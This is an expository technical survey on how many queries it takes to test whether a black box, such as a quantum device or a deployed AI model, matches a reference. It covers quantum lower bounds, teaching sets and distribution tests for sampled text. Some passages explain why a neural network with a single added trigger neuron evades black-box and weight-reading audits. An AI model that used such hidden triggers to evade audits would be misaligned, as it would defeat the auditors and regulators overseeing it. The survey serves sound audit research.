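Xie and colleagues use the polynomial method to prove that order 1/√ε queries is the best possible. If a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its probability of rejecting is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the bits that record where f and g differ. Averaging over all arrangements of these differences turns this into a polynomial in one variable, the number of inputs on which f and g differ.

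For a valid test, that polynomial is at most 1/3 when there are no disagreements and at least 2/3 when there are εN, so it must rise by at least 1/3 over a short stretch at the start of its range. Because it is a probability, it must also stay between 0 and 1 at every whole number up to N. A polynomial bounded over such a long range can rise that steeply only if its degree is high, at least about 1/√(3ε). Since the degree is at most 2T, the tester needs at least half that many queries. At ε = 10⁻⁶ this lower bound is 289 queries, while the known-rate test uses 785.

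The speed-up extends beyond uniformly random inputs. Montanaro and de Wolf note that amplitude amplification speeds up any classical tester with one-sided error, because the quantum algorithm can search for random bits that make the tester reject. If an auditor has a program that turns random bits into realistic inputs, the quantum test can therefore use that program's distribution.

Quantum queries also help with tolerant tests. The tester can use amplitude estimation to measure the angle by which each step rotates the arrow, rather than look for a single disagreement. Separating mismatch rates ε₁ and ε₂ this way takes on the order of √ε₂/(ε₂ − ε₁) queries, the square root of the classical number. For rates of 1% and 2%, the classical formula gives 200 queries and the quantum formula gives about 14, ignoring constant factors.

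However, the quadratic saving requires a box that the tester can use repeatedly during a computation, on inputs it chooses. *Quantum Copy Complexity of Testing Monotonicity and Other Properties* (Naik, 2026) studies testers that only receive copies of a quantum state in which every input appears alongside its answer. For an equality test, such copies give no quadratic saving. The states for f and g overlap by 1 − ε, so t copies overlap by (1 − ε)ᵗ, and the two cases remain hard to tell apart until t is of order 1/ε.

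### Testing quantum devices in the worst case

Engineers who build quantum computers face the equality problem with a quantum black box. They want to know whether a device carries out a specified operation on n qubits. The specification is usually a *unitary* operation, meaning it is reversible and free of noise. The device may be noisy, so physicists describe it as a *channel*, their term for any process that turns quantum states into quantum states. The number of queries the test needs depends on the dimension d = 2ⁿ, the number of amplitudes the device acts on.

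The standard measure of closeness is the *diamond distance* D, which ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the tester gets the device or a perfect implementation, for a single use. The tester may prepare any input, including one entangled with a second system kept in the laboratory, and make any measurement. The best possible probability of guessing correctly which one it was is 1/2 + D/4, or 52.5% at D = 0.1.

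This is a worst-case distance because the tester picks the most revealing input. Bao and Wang (2026) recall a formula for it in *Optimal Diamond Distance Estimation for Unitary Channels*. Applied to phase queries, the formula gives a distance of 2, the maximum, between two functions that differ on a single input out of N, however large N is.

In *Strict Hierarchy for Quantum Channel Certification to Unitary*, Chen, Wang and Zhang (2026) determined how many queries a tester needs to distinguish a device that matches a unitary specification from one at diamond distance ε or more from it. The number depends on what the tester can do between queries. For a 20-qubit device, the dimension d is 1,048,576.

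| What the tester has | Queries, up to a constant | 20 qubits, ε = 0.1, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| No quantum memory, so a measurement after every query | d/ε² | 105 million |
| Quantum memory that lasts between queries | d/ε | 10.5 million |
| The device's circuit, which the tester can also run backwards | √d/ε | 10,240 |

The constants are fairly large. For the version without memory, Chen and colleagues give a count of 8d ln(1/δ)/ε² queries, where δ is the chance of missing a bad device. With δ = 1/3, that comes to about 920 million queries for the 20-qubit device.

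Without memory, the tester prepares two d-dimensional systems in a maximally entangled state, sends one of them through the device, and then applies the reverse of the specified operation. The tester then checks whether the pair is back in its original state. A perfect device always passes. A device at distance ε fails each check with probability at least ε²/(8d). This bound shrinks as d grows because the entangled pair spreads its weight evenly over d directions, and the device may be wrong in only one of them.

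With memory, the tester can apply the device and the reversed specification many times in a row before measuring. Small errors then add up, and after n repetitions the distance is at least about n/2 times its original size, as long as the total stays small. The tester doesn't know the size of the error in advance, so it tries 1, 2, 4, 8 and more repetitions in turn. This replaces one factor of 1/ε with a constant.

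With the circuit, the tester can also use amplitude estimation. The failure probability of order ε²/d corresponds to an amplitude of order ε/√d, and detecting it takes √d/ε uses. But the device is then hardly a black box, because the tester needs the full circuit that implements it, including the parts normally lost to the environment, and must be able to run that circuit in reverse.

For unitary devices, measuring the distance takes no more queries than a pass-or-fail test. Bao and Wang estimate the diamond distance between two unknown unitaries to within ε using order √d/ε queries to both and their inverses, which matches the lower bound for the pass-or-fail test. A complete description of the device would take order d²/ε queries, or about 10¹³ in the 20-qubit example.

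### A device that errs on one unknown state

The factor of d comes from a kind of fault that Jeon and Oh (2025) consider in *On the query complexity of unitary channel certification*. A device should leave every state unchanged, but it adds a small phase to one state ψ and to the component of any other input along ψ. The tester does not know ψ, and a randomly chosen input has only about 1/d of its weight along ψ.

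A tester that knew ψ could succeed with on the order of 1/ε² queries, whatever the dimension. The difficulty comes entirely from not knowing ψ. Jeon and Oh show that each query can increase the difference between a perfect device and a randomly chosen faulty one by at most about ε/√d, so even a tester with quantum memory needs on the order of √d/ε queries.

Jeon and Oh also give an algorithm that reaches this bound for unitary devices, provided the tester can run them backwards. The algorithm starts from a random state and, if the device alters that state at all, rotates it away from where it started. As in the function test, the right number of rotations depends on the unknown size of the error. They therefore vary the rotation angles according to a polynomial chosen to make the result reliable for nearly every starting state and any error large enough to matter.

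Such faults seem to be rare in practice. Jeon and Oh defined a natural probability distribution over unitary devices at distance exactly ε from the specification, and proved that order 1/ε² queries suffice for all but an exponentially small fraction of them. The tester only has to send random states through the device and check whether they come back unchanged. In simulations of 200 random devices in each of dimensions 4, 32 and 256, about 100,000 queries were enough at ε = 0.01, regardless of dimension. In a typical device the error affects many directions at once, so almost any input reveals some of it.

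Jeon and Oh argue that ordinary noise is unlikely to produce the hard device, because adding a phase to exactly one state requires a coordinated operation on all the qubits. This is a good argument about manufacturing faults, but it doesn't rule out a supplier deliberately building the rare device that is hard to detect.

### Average-case distance

The other way to remove the factor of d is to test for a weaker guarantee. Rosenthal, Aaronson and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Channel Testing in Average-Case Distance*, first proved that testing in diamond distance against any fixed channel with at least two output dimensions takes at least on the order of √d/ε queries, even for the most powerful tester. They attribute this to the distance's worst-case definition, under which two devices can be far apart even if they behave alike on all inputs except those near one state.

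They then studied a distance that replaces the most revealing input with a fixed one, half of a maximally entangled pair. Up to a constant factor, this distance equals the average difference over random inputs, and it generalises the mismatch rate used for classical functions. For a unitary specification, on the order of 1/ε² queries are enough in any dimension, so the 20-qubit test at ε = 0.1 needs about 100 queries instead of millions, ignoring constant factors.

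The two distances can differ greatly for the same device. If a 20-qubit device has a diamond distance of 0.1 because of a fault on one state, its average-case distance is about 2ε/√d, or 0.0002. A test designed to detect average-case distances of 0.1 will almost certainly pass it. Setting the test to 0.0002 would catch the fault, but 1/ε² would then be about 26 million and would again depend on d.

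The appropriate distance depends on how people will use the device. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that in some applications, including quantum teleportation, the device always receives half of a maximally entangled pair. The average-case distance then measures exactly the error that users experience. The diamond distance is needed when a computation might feed the device any state.

Some references take many queries to test against even under the average-case distance. Rosenthal and colleagues show that a tester without extra qubits or adaptive choices needs a number of queries proportional to the input dimension when the reference is a channel that discards its input and outputs a completely random state. *Lower bounds for testing the completely depolarizing channel* (Ghosh, Jackson and Datta, 2026) shows that testing against the same reference in diamond distance takes at least order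 d²/ε² queries when input and output both have dimension d, even with quantum memory and adaptive queries. For 20 qubits at ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹⁴ queries, ten million times as many as a tester with quantum memory needs when the reference is a unitary.

### When the box is unreliable

Amplitude amplification relies on hundreds or thousands of rotations in the same direction. In *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle*, Regev and Schiff (2012) studied a box that fails to act on each query with probability p. A failed query leaves the state unchanged, and the tester cannot tell that it failed.

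Each step of Grover's search consists of two reflections, one of which uses the box. If the box fails to act, two copies of the other reflection occur in a row and cancel. The reflections then alternate in the opposite order, so the arrow representing the quantum state rotates backwards. Repeated failures make the arrow move back and forth at random. A steady rotation reaches its target in about √N steps, but a random walk over the same distance takes about N.

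Regev and Schiff prove that no cleverer algorithm avoids this. To tell whether one input in N is marked, any quantum algorithm needs more than

pN / (10(1 − p))

queries. With N = 10¹² and a failure rate of 1%, that is over a billion, compared with about 785,000 for a perfect box. At this N, a failure rate of about one in 130,000 already pushes the bound above the cost with a perfect box. Chen and colleagues trace their d/ε lower bound for testers with quantum memory to the same hard case, which explains why noisy devices cost more to test than the unitary ones of Jeon and Oh.

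An audit can also wrongly reject a box that equals the reference. In the circuit of Xie and colleagues, the signs from f and g cancel only if both queries work. If f skips a query, the signs from g remain, and the test may reject the box. A direct search followed by a reliable classical check would avoid this error.

More recent work shows that the loss depends on the kind of noise. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (2024) gives a general method for making quantum algorithms robust to failures like these, but it turns q queries into roughly q³. Some quantum advantage remains if the original advantage was more than cubic. An equality test has only a quadratic advantage, so its √N queries would become about N^1.5, more than the N queries needed to try every input.

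Shen and Choi (2026), in *Oracle Distillation*, obtained a more hopeful result for noise that hits each qubit independently after each query. Their method spreads each query over many weak ones, so that it can correct errors before they reveal or disturb the intended input. Grover's search then keeps an advantage for large enough inputs if the error rate per qubit is below about 0.05%, and the advantage approaches quadratic as the rate falls. Just under that threshold, the method would work even though more than 99% of queries on 10,000 qubits would have errors.

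The timing of the noise matters. *Addendum to "Quantum Search with Noisy Oracle"* (2024) proves that constant noise on one qubit of the query forces the tester to make a number of queries proportional to N, even if the tester knows which qubit is noisy. The bound also covers independent noise on every qubit both before and after the query. Shen and Choi's method can handle noise that occurs before and during a query only if the tester can stop the box partway through and act on the qubits. The operator of a remote service would have to allow this.

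### What this means for audits of AI models

A language model's text interface accepts one prompt at a time. Even if an auditor could send the provider a superposition of prompts, the server would have to read it as ordinary text, which would measure it. The model would then answer a single random prompt, so the auditor would have made a classical query.

Recording the answers and loading them into a quantum computer doesn't help, because the auditor would first have to collect all of them with classical queries. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) warns more generally that loading arbitrary data takes time proportional to its size, which can cancel a quantum advantage.

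To make real quantum queries, someone would have to run the model on a quantum computer, which is possible in principle but requires the model's weights. *Technical Report* (2024), a study of quantum computing for verifying computer networks, points out that the function in a practical Grover search is usually a known program rather than an oracle. Regev and Schiff note that their impossibility result does not apply when the tester has the box's circuit, because standard error correction can then protect the whole computation. But an auditor who has the weights or circuit has white-box access and is no longer limited to queries.

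The quantum computer would also have to be fast enough. *Technical Report* works through a search for one solution among 2³² inputs. If a classical check takes 10 milliseconds, trying them all takes 497 days. A quantum search needs only about 65,000 checks, so it finishes in slightly over 18 hours even if each check takes a full second. A quantum equality test for a mismatch rate of one in a million uses only about 1,100 times fewer queries than a classical one, so it loses its advantage if running the model in superposition is more than 1,100 times slower than running it normally. The auditor can also spread classical queries over many machines at once, but the steps of one quantum search must run in sequence.

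The overhead of error correction usually outweighs a quadratic speed-up on early quantum machines, according to several analyses summarised in *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026). These analyses concern much smaller computations than running a language model.

Even a perfect quantum computer would not make testing exact equality practical. If f differs from g on one input in N, a quantum search still needs on the order of √N queries. Finding a single deviating prompt among Llama 3's 1.2 × 10⁵¹ ten-token prompts would take about 2.7 × 10²⁵ steps, or about 860 million years at a billion steps per second. The √N lower bound rules out any substantially faster quantum algorithm that uses no information about f beyond the answers to its queries.

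## When does knowing the structure of the function give certainty?

An auditor who knows that f belongs to a restricted class of functions can sometimes establish with a handful of queries that f equals g on every input. This works if every other function in the class differs from g on a large share of inputs, because f then cannot differ from g on only a few inputs.

Suppose a class C contains g, and every other function in C has a mismatch rate with g of at least Δ under the test distribution. If f also belongs to C, it either equals g or is Δ-far from it, so no box falls into the promise gap. The basic test with ε = Δ then decides between the two cases. After

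k = ln(1/η)/Δ

matching queries, the auditor can conclude that f equals g everywhere, and this method passes a box that differs from g with probability at most η.

The conclusion covers every input, so it no longer depends on the test distribution. The auditor can draw inputs from whichever distribution makes Δ large, usually the uniform one, and the result still holds for the inputs users send.

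### Polynomials, linear functions and decision trees

Polynomials over a large finite field are the most favourable case. A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the integers modulo a prime. Jack Schwartz and Richard Zippel independently found that a nonzero polynomial of degree d over a finite field F is zero on at most a fraction d/|F| of inputs, where |F| is the number of elements in F. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore disagree on at least a fraction 1 − d/|F| of inputs, because their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d.

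The proof is by induction on the number of variables. A nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d roots, so a random value is a root with probability at most d/|F|. With more variables, let i be the highest power of x₁ that occurs, and let q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies x₁ⁱ. Since q has degree at most d − i, by induction random values for the other variables make q zero with probability at most (d − i)/|F|. If q is not zero, fixing those values leaves a polynomial of degree i in x₁, and a random x₁ is a root with probability at most i/|F|. The two bounds add up to d/|F|.

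Modulo the prime 1,009, two different polynomials of degree 10 agree on at most 1% of inputs, so one query at a random input tells them apart at least 99% of the time. This helps compare formulas that are too long to multiply out. The product (x₁ + y₁)(x₂ + y₂)…(x₅₀ + y₅₀) has about 10¹⁵ terms when expanded, but evaluating it at random numbers takes only 50 additions and 49 multiplications. Modulo a prime near one billion, one such evaluation fails to distinguish the product from a different polynomial of degree 50 with probability at most about 5 in 100 million.

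The bound is trivial when d is at least the number of elements in the field. For example, over the field with two elements, 0 and 1, the product of all n variables has degree n and equals 1 only when every variable is 1.

A linear Boolean function uses a fixed subset of the input bits and returns 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, because at least one bit is used by one function and ignored by the other. Flipping that bit changes one function's output but not the other's, so each input on which they agree pairs up with one on which they disagree. Five random queries therefore detect a difference between two linear functions with about 97% probability, regardless of how many bits the inputs have.

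A decision tree of depth k reads at most k bits of an input before giving its output, and the value of each bit determines which one it reads next. If two such trees give different outputs on some input, they also differ on every input with the same values in the bits they read. Together they read at most 2k bits, so they differ on at least a 2^(−2k) fraction of all inputs. At depth 10, this minimum is about one in a million, so the auditor would need about 3.1 million random queries to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference.

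A better argument reduces this to about 3,070. It uses the fact that a decision tree of depth k computes a polynomial of degree at most k, here with ordinary numbers as coefficients. This fact is classical and also appears in *Low-degree learning and the metric entropy of polynomials* (2022). The difference between two such trees is also a polynomial of degree at most k, so if the trees differ at all, they differ on at least a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs.

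This, too, follows by induction on the number of variables. Setting x₁ to 0 and then to 1 splits the inputs into two halves. If the polynomial is nonzero somewhere in both halves, then by the claim for fewer variables it is nonzero on at least 2^(−k) of each half. If it vanishes on one half, it has a factor of x₁ or 1 − x₁. The other factor has degree at most k − 1, so it is nonzero on at least 2^(−(k−1)) of the remaining half, which is 2^(−k) of all inputs. The bound cannot be improved, because a tree that outputs 1 only when the first k bits are all 1 differs from the constant 0 on exactly 2^(−k) of inputs.

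| Class known to contain f and g | Smallest mismatch rate Δ | Random queries for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials of degree 10 modulo 1,009 | 99% | 1 |
| Linear Boolean functions | 50% | 5 |
| Decision trees of depth 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 |
| Decision trees of depth 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about 3.1 million |

### Teaching sets

Random queries leave a small chance of error, and the guarantee holds only if the provider fixed f before the auditor drew them. A provider who learned the five queries in advance could easily find another linear function that matches g on all of them. An auditor can avoid both problems by choosing queries so that no other function in the class matches g on all of them. *From Exact Learning to Computing Boolean Functions and Back Again* (Goschin, 2012) calls such a set of queries, together with g's answers, a *teaching set*. If f belongs to the class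 and matches g on a teaching set, f equals g with certainty, even if the provider knew the queries in advance.

For linear functions on 100 bits, the 100 inputs that contain a single 1 form a teaching set, because the output on each input shows whether the function depends on the bit set to 1. Random inputs work almost as well. There are 2¹⁰⁰ linear functions, and each one other than g agrees with g on k random inputs with probability 2^(−k), so 105 random inputs distinguish g from all the others with at least 95% probability.

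Yan and Zhang use the same idea to keep a fairness audit accurate if the company later changes its model. Their auditor knows only which class the model belongs to, and chooses queries so that every model in the class that fits the answers has nearly the same fairness gap. If the company switches to another of these models, the audit's estimate stays within the stated error. For linear classifiers with d weights and well-behaved inputs, an auditor can do this by learning the model approximately, with on the order of d·log(1/ε) queries, where ε is the error. With 10 weights and an error of 0.001, that is about 70 queries, ignoring constants. Random sampling would take on the order of 1/ε², or a million, and the company could still manipulate the result.

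The size of a teaching set can vary greatly within one class. A *threshold function* adds up weighted input bits and returns 1 if the sum reaches a given threshold, as a simple artificial neuron does. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, calls an input essential for g if flipping g's answer on it gives another threshold function. A teaching set must include every essential input, because otherwise the auditor could not rule out the flipped function. For threshold functions, the essential inputs alone are enough.

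The majority function on three bits has six essential inputs, all except 000 and 111. Suppose f is a threshold function and matches the majority on those six. Each weight alone is below the threshold, but any two together reach it. So every weight is positive, all three together also reach the threshold, and f must return 1 on 111. The toy box that returns 0 on 111 is therefore not a threshold function, and an auditor who knew that f was a threshold function would not need to query 111.

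Anthony proves that the smallest teaching set has at most 2n inputs on average, over all threshold functions on n bits. For 20 bits, that is an average of at most 40 inputs out of more than a million. But the constant function 0 needs every input in its teaching set, because a threshold function can return 1 on any one input and 0 on all others. Finding the smallest teaching set can also take a lot of work, since Anthony's check of whether one input is essential involves a condition for each of the other inputs.

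### A very simple class that still requires every query

Learning theorists often measure how rich a class is by its *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. As defined in *2 Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (2015), a class shatters a set of inputs if its members produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on that set. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters. When it is low, a modest number of random examples is enough to learn a function in the class approximately, which raises the question of whether exact equality is also easy to check.

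A low VC dimension does not guarantee that a few queries are enough for certainty. Suppose there are N possible inputs, and the class contains the constant 0 and, for each input, the function that returns 1 there and 0 elsewhere. This class has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because one member returns 0 on it and another returns 1, but it cannot shatter two, because no member returns 1 on both. Yet if g is the constant 0, the auditor has to query all N inputs, just as without any knowledge of the class. *On teaching sets of k-threshold functions* (2015) uses the same fact to show that some richer classes also have members for which every input must be queried.

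The number of queries needed depends on the reference. If g is instead the function that returns 1 only on 101, a single query on 101 shows whether the black box equals g, because no other function in the class returns 1 there. Goschin calculates that the average teaching set in this class has about two inputs. According to *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015), every class of VC dimension 1 has some member that a single query can certify.

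For an auditor, however, the constant 0 is often the reference that matters. If 1 stands for a harmful answer, the approved model never gives it, and the test must distinguish that model from ones that give it on a single input. VC dimension does help in a game about catching triggers while a model is in use, described in a later section.

### Why neural networks give no such help

A single artificial neuron can respond to exactly one binary input. For example, a neuron with weights of +1, −1 and +1 and a threshold of 2 responds only to 101, because 101 gives a sum of 2 and every other three-bit input gives a smaller sum. The same method works for any chosen input of any length. Each weight is +1 where the input has a 1 and −1 where it has a 0, and the threshold is the number of 1s.

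Adding or subtracting this neuron's output in a network that computes g can change the network's answer on that one input alone. The toy f does this by computing the majority and subtracting the output of a neuron that responds to 111. So if the auditor knows only that f is a neural network, perhaps with one more neuron than g, the smallest possible mismatch rate is Δ = 2^(−n) for n input bits. At 100 bits, detecting a mismatch at this rate with 95% probability would take about 4 × 10³⁰ random queries. Choosing the queries would not help much, because every input is essential.

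### Testing a network by reading its weights

Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, got much better numbers by giving the tester white-box access, where each query reads one weight of the network. Their basic network takes n bits, passes them through one layer of m hidden neurons and returns one bit.

They also define distance differently. A network is (ε, δ)-far from computing a function if no change to a share ε of the weights in each layer can reduce its mismatch rate on uniformly random inputs to δ. A network that is wrong on many inputs can therefore count as close if changing a few weights would fix it.

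With this access and distance, Czumaj and Sohler can test whether a network always returns 0 by reading a number of weights that does not depend on the network's size. The tester picks some input bits and hidden neurons at random and keeps only the connections between them. It then runs this small network on all its inputs, with a slight bias towards 0, and rejects if the output is ever 1. The result extends to networks with a fixed number of layers and to networks with several output bits.

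The tester reads on the order of 1/ε⁶ weights, up to logarithmic factors. With the constants in the proof, that is about 10²² weights for ε = 0.1 and an error probability of 1/3, far more than any existing model has. The theorem is therefore mainly a result about structure. It shows that when a network is far from computing 0, small random parts of it are enough to detect this.

Czumaj and Sohler compare their tester with random input queries on a network that has two groups of input bits. Bits in the first group raise the output, and bits in the second, which is twice as large, lower it with twice the weight. The network returns 1 only if the first group contains more than twice as many 1s as the second. With 4,000 bits in the first group and 8,000 in the second, a random input makes it return 1 with probability below 10^(−200), but their tester, which reads the weights, reliably rejects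 the network. Black-box auditors can do much better than random inputs by choosing inputs with a single 1, since the network returns 1 whenever that 1 is in the first group. If the network has 120,000 input bits in all, trying about 90 random inputs of this kind gives a 95% chance of finding one that makes it return 1.

The weight-reading tester is not guaranteed to detect a single-input trigger. Disconnecting one hidden neuron changes only one of the m weights leading to the output, and the theorem assumes ε is larger than 1/m. A network that returns 0 except when one added neuron fires therefore counts as close to the constant 0, so the tester may accept it.

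The distance is so coarse that every large enough network of the basic kind is close to either the constant 0 or the function that returns 1 whenever any input bit is 1. With 10,000 input bits, a large hidden layer and δ = 1%, changing about 5% of the weights is always enough to reach one of them. Czumaj and Sohler also show that the constant-size test depends on uniformly random inputs. If the inputs come from an unknown distribution, the number of queries must grow almost in proportion to n.

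Even an auditor who reads every weight may be unable to prove exact equality. Czumaj and Sohler prove that deciding whether a network of this kind returns 0 on all inputs is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast method. Comparing two networks is closely related, because f equals g exactly when a network that computes their difference always returns 0.

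### Why queries cannot establish the class

The minimum-distance argument assumes that f belongs to the class C. An auditor might hope to check this with queries too, and for linear functions Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld found a remarkably cheap test:

1. Draw two random inputs x and y.
2. Form a third input z that has a 1 exactly where x and y differ.
3. Query f on all three, and reject if f(z) is not the sum of f(x) and f(y), counting 1 + 1 as 0.

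A linear function always passes. If f differs from every linear function on at least a share ε of inputs, each round rejects with probability at least ε, so order 1/ε queries are enough for inputs of any length. The tester must be able to choose z based on x and y. Chen, De and Servedio (2019), in *Testing noisy linear functions for sparsity*, note that a tester who sees f only on random inputs needs order n of them, because with fewer, some linear function usually fits all the answers, whatever f is.

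But a function that is linear except on one input almost always passes. With 100-bit inputs, a round includes the exceptional input with probability at most 3/2¹⁰⁰. Random queries cannot show that a program is exactly linear, though they can correct one that is nearly linear, as a later section explains.

Combining this test with the five equality queries therefore has no advantage over the basic equality test. If f passes both, the auditor has evidence that f is ε-close to some linear function and that this function is g, which means only that f is ε-close to g. For ε = 1% and 95% detection, the linearity test alone takes about 900 queries, while the basic equality test supports the same conclusion with about 300 and doesn't rely on the class of linear functions.

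Testers for other classes have the same limit. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) lists efficient testers for several classes, including threshold functions and decision trees. Each may accept a function outside its class if the function is not ε-far from that class. The paper also studies testers that can query only inputs from a natural distribution, such as existing documents. These testers must accept any function that agrees with a member of the class on that distribution, whatever it does on other inputs.

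Goschin proves that verifying exact membership in a class requires querying every input that a teaching set leaves out. A teaching set is a set of inputs whose answers identify f within the class. Combined with answers proving that f belongs to the class, those answers identify f among all possible functions, which is possible only if the two sets together cover every input. For the majority function on three bits, the teaching set for threshold functions leaves out 000 and 111, and the toy f deviates at 111. For a threshold function on 20 bits with a teaching set of 40 inputs, proving membership takes at least 1,048,536 queries.

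The guarantee that f belongs to the class must therefore come from something other than queries. Yan and Zhang assume that the regulator knows the class. In practice, a regulator might inspect the code of a lender's scoring system to confirm that it computes a weighted sum, without seeing the weights, and then test equality with a few queries. The inspection would have to cover the whole service, because one line of code that checks for a particular applicant before the formula runs would put the system outside the class. For a large neural network, even a perfect guarantee would not be enough, because a function known to be a network could still differ from the reference on a single input.

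## How is equality tested when a model's answers are random text?

An auditor can compare two models whose answers are random by collecting many answers from each and checking whether both collections could have come from the same probability distribution. When answers are longer than a few words, there are so many possible answers that no feasible test can detect every difference. Practical tests therefore compare one feature of the answers, such as how often each word appears in each position, and they miss any change that leaves this feature the same.

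### From mismatches to distances

A language model gives each prompt x a probability distribution over answers y, written P(y | x) for the reference and Q(y | x) for the black box. Counting mismatches no longer works, because if two identical models each output "heads" on half of all coin flips, their answers will differ half the time.

The *total variation distance* compares the probabilities instead. For one prompt, it is half the sum of the differences over all answers:

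TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|.

Total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for models that have no possible answers in common. If two models output only "heads" or "tails", and the reference outputs "heads" 50% of the time and the black box 60%, the distance is 0.1. Someone who sees one answer, equally likely to come from either model, can correctly guess which model produced it at most 55% of the time.

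The auditor draws prompts as well as answers, so the distance between two models is the average of this quantity over prompts from the test distribution. If both models always give the same answer to the same prompt, the quantity is 1 on prompts where their answers differ and 0 elsewhere, so the distance is again the mismatch rate.

The basic test has one-sided error, meaning it never flags an honest provider, but this no longer holds when answers are random. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every text some probability, so no single answer proves that another model wrote it. Each of the tests below therefore has some chance of flagging an honest provider, usually 1% to 10%.

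### How many answers a general test needs

Let m be the number of possible answers to a prompt, and suppose the auditor wants to detect any distance of at least ε between the black box's answer distribution and the reference's. An auditor who knows the reference's probabilities needs on the order of √m/ε² answers from the black box, according to *Optimal Testing for Properties of Distributions* (2015). With the reference model's weights, an auditor can compute these probabilities for any given text. An auditor who can only sample the reference, for example through its developer's paid service, needs more answers. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) gives a test that uses on the order of m^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √m/ε² samples from each model, whichever is larger.

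The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem. Onak (2009), in *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently*, recalls a hard case in which the reference gives all m answers equally often and the black box uses only a random half of them. Their distance is 1/2, but until an answer repeats, the auditor sees a list of different random answers in both cases. Two answers match with probability 1/m for the reference and 2/m for the black box. With a million possible answers, 1,000 samples contain about 500,000 pairs, so the auditor expects an average of about 0.5 matching pairs from the reference and 1 from the black box. It takes a few thousand samples to tell them apart reliably.

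Smaller distances take more samples to detect. Suppose the black box makes half of the answers more common by a factor of 1 + 2ε and the others rarer by a factor of 1 − 2ε, so that its distance from the reference is ε. Two of its answers then match with probability (1 + 4ε²)/m. Among k samples, the reference gives about k²/(2m) matching pairs, with a standard deviation of about k/√(2m), and the black box gives about 2ε²k²/m more. This excess is larger than the standard deviation once k exceeds about √m/(2.8ε²), which agrees with the bound.

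When both distributions are unknown, common answers make it harder to detect a difference in the rare ones. Suppose half of each model's output consists of about k fairly common answers that both models share, and the other half is spread over m rare answers that the models share either completely or not at all. In k samples from each model, shared rare answers produce about k²/m matches between the two collections. The common answers produce about k matches, but that number varies randomly by about √k. This variation hides the difference until k²/m exceeds √k, which happens when k reaches about m^(2/3). An auditor who knows the reference's probabilities can exclude the common answers.

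A tolerant test needs many more samples for distributions than for functions. Gregory and Paul Valiant proved that when the two thresholds are fixed, it takes order m/log m samples, which is nearly as many as the number of possible answers, m.

Two quantum tests need fewer queries, but neither works through a text interface. *New Results on Quantum Property Testing* (Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues, 2010) gives a test that compares an unknown distribution with a known one in about m^(1/3) queries, and shows that no quantum test can do substantially better. It also cites a test that compares two unknown distributions in about √m queries.

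The table applies these formulas to three kinds of answer, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It leaves out constant factors and the dependence on ε.

| Kind of test | Order of queries | A number from 1 to 100 | One token | Ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a known distribution | √m | 10 | 316 | 10²⁵ |
| Between two unknown distributions | m^(2/3) | 22 | 2,154 | 2 × 10³³ |
| Tolerant | m/log m | 22 | 8,686 | 9 × 10⁴⁷ |
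| Quantum, against a known distribution | m^(1/3) | 5 | 46 | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

For ε = 0.1, the numbers in the first row are 100 times larger. Testing one token then takes about 32,000 queries. Bruckner (2026) paid about $34 for 326,000 one-word answers in *One Token Is Enough*, so 32,000 would cost about $3. Testing ten tokens would take 10²⁷ queries, or 32 billion years at a billion queries a second.

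An auditor needs relatively few extra samples to be more confident in a test's verdict. *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017) gives a test that reaches the same confidence with fewer samples than repeating a test and taking the majority verdict.

These are all worst-case numbers. Gao and colleagues point out that a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each position, so real answers are less varied than the vocabulary allows. Still, their experiments used 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens, or about 10²⁵⁷ possible combinations of prompt and answer for a Llama 3 model. They tested with 250 samples from each side, and no test of that size can detect every difference.

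### Comparing one feature of the answers

Practical tests avoid the problem by reducing each answer to something simpler, called a statistic. For example, an auditor might record only whether an answer is in English. This leaves two possible outcomes instead of 10⁵⁰, so a few hundred samples are enough to compare the model with the reference.

Reducing answers to a statistic can shrink the total variation distance between two models but can never increase it. So if the statistic has different distributions for the two models, the models differ, but they may also differ in ways that leave its distribution unchanged.

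### Matching words position by position

The statistic of Gao and colleagues is the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which measures the distance between the average features of two samples. Their test works like this:

1. Collect about ten answers per prompt from the reference and from the black box.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions where both have the same token.
3. Add the average count for pairs within the reference's answers to the average for pairs within the black box's answers, then subtract twice the average for pairs with one answer from each.
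4. Simulate the audit 1,000 times with the reference on both sides, and flag the black box if its result is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

The test in effect compares how often each token appears at each position, one position at a time. Suppose the reference answers "yes yes" or "no no" equally often, and the black box answers "yes no" or "no yes" equally often. Both models produce each word half the time at each position, so the expected discrepancy is zero, even though they never give the same answer.

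Gao and colleagues also tried versions of the test that can detect any difference, given enough samples. One counts only pairs of identical answers, and a small sample of 50-token answers may contain no such pairs (the birthday problem). The position-by-position test cannot detect some differences, but it was much better at detecting the changes that providers were likely to make.

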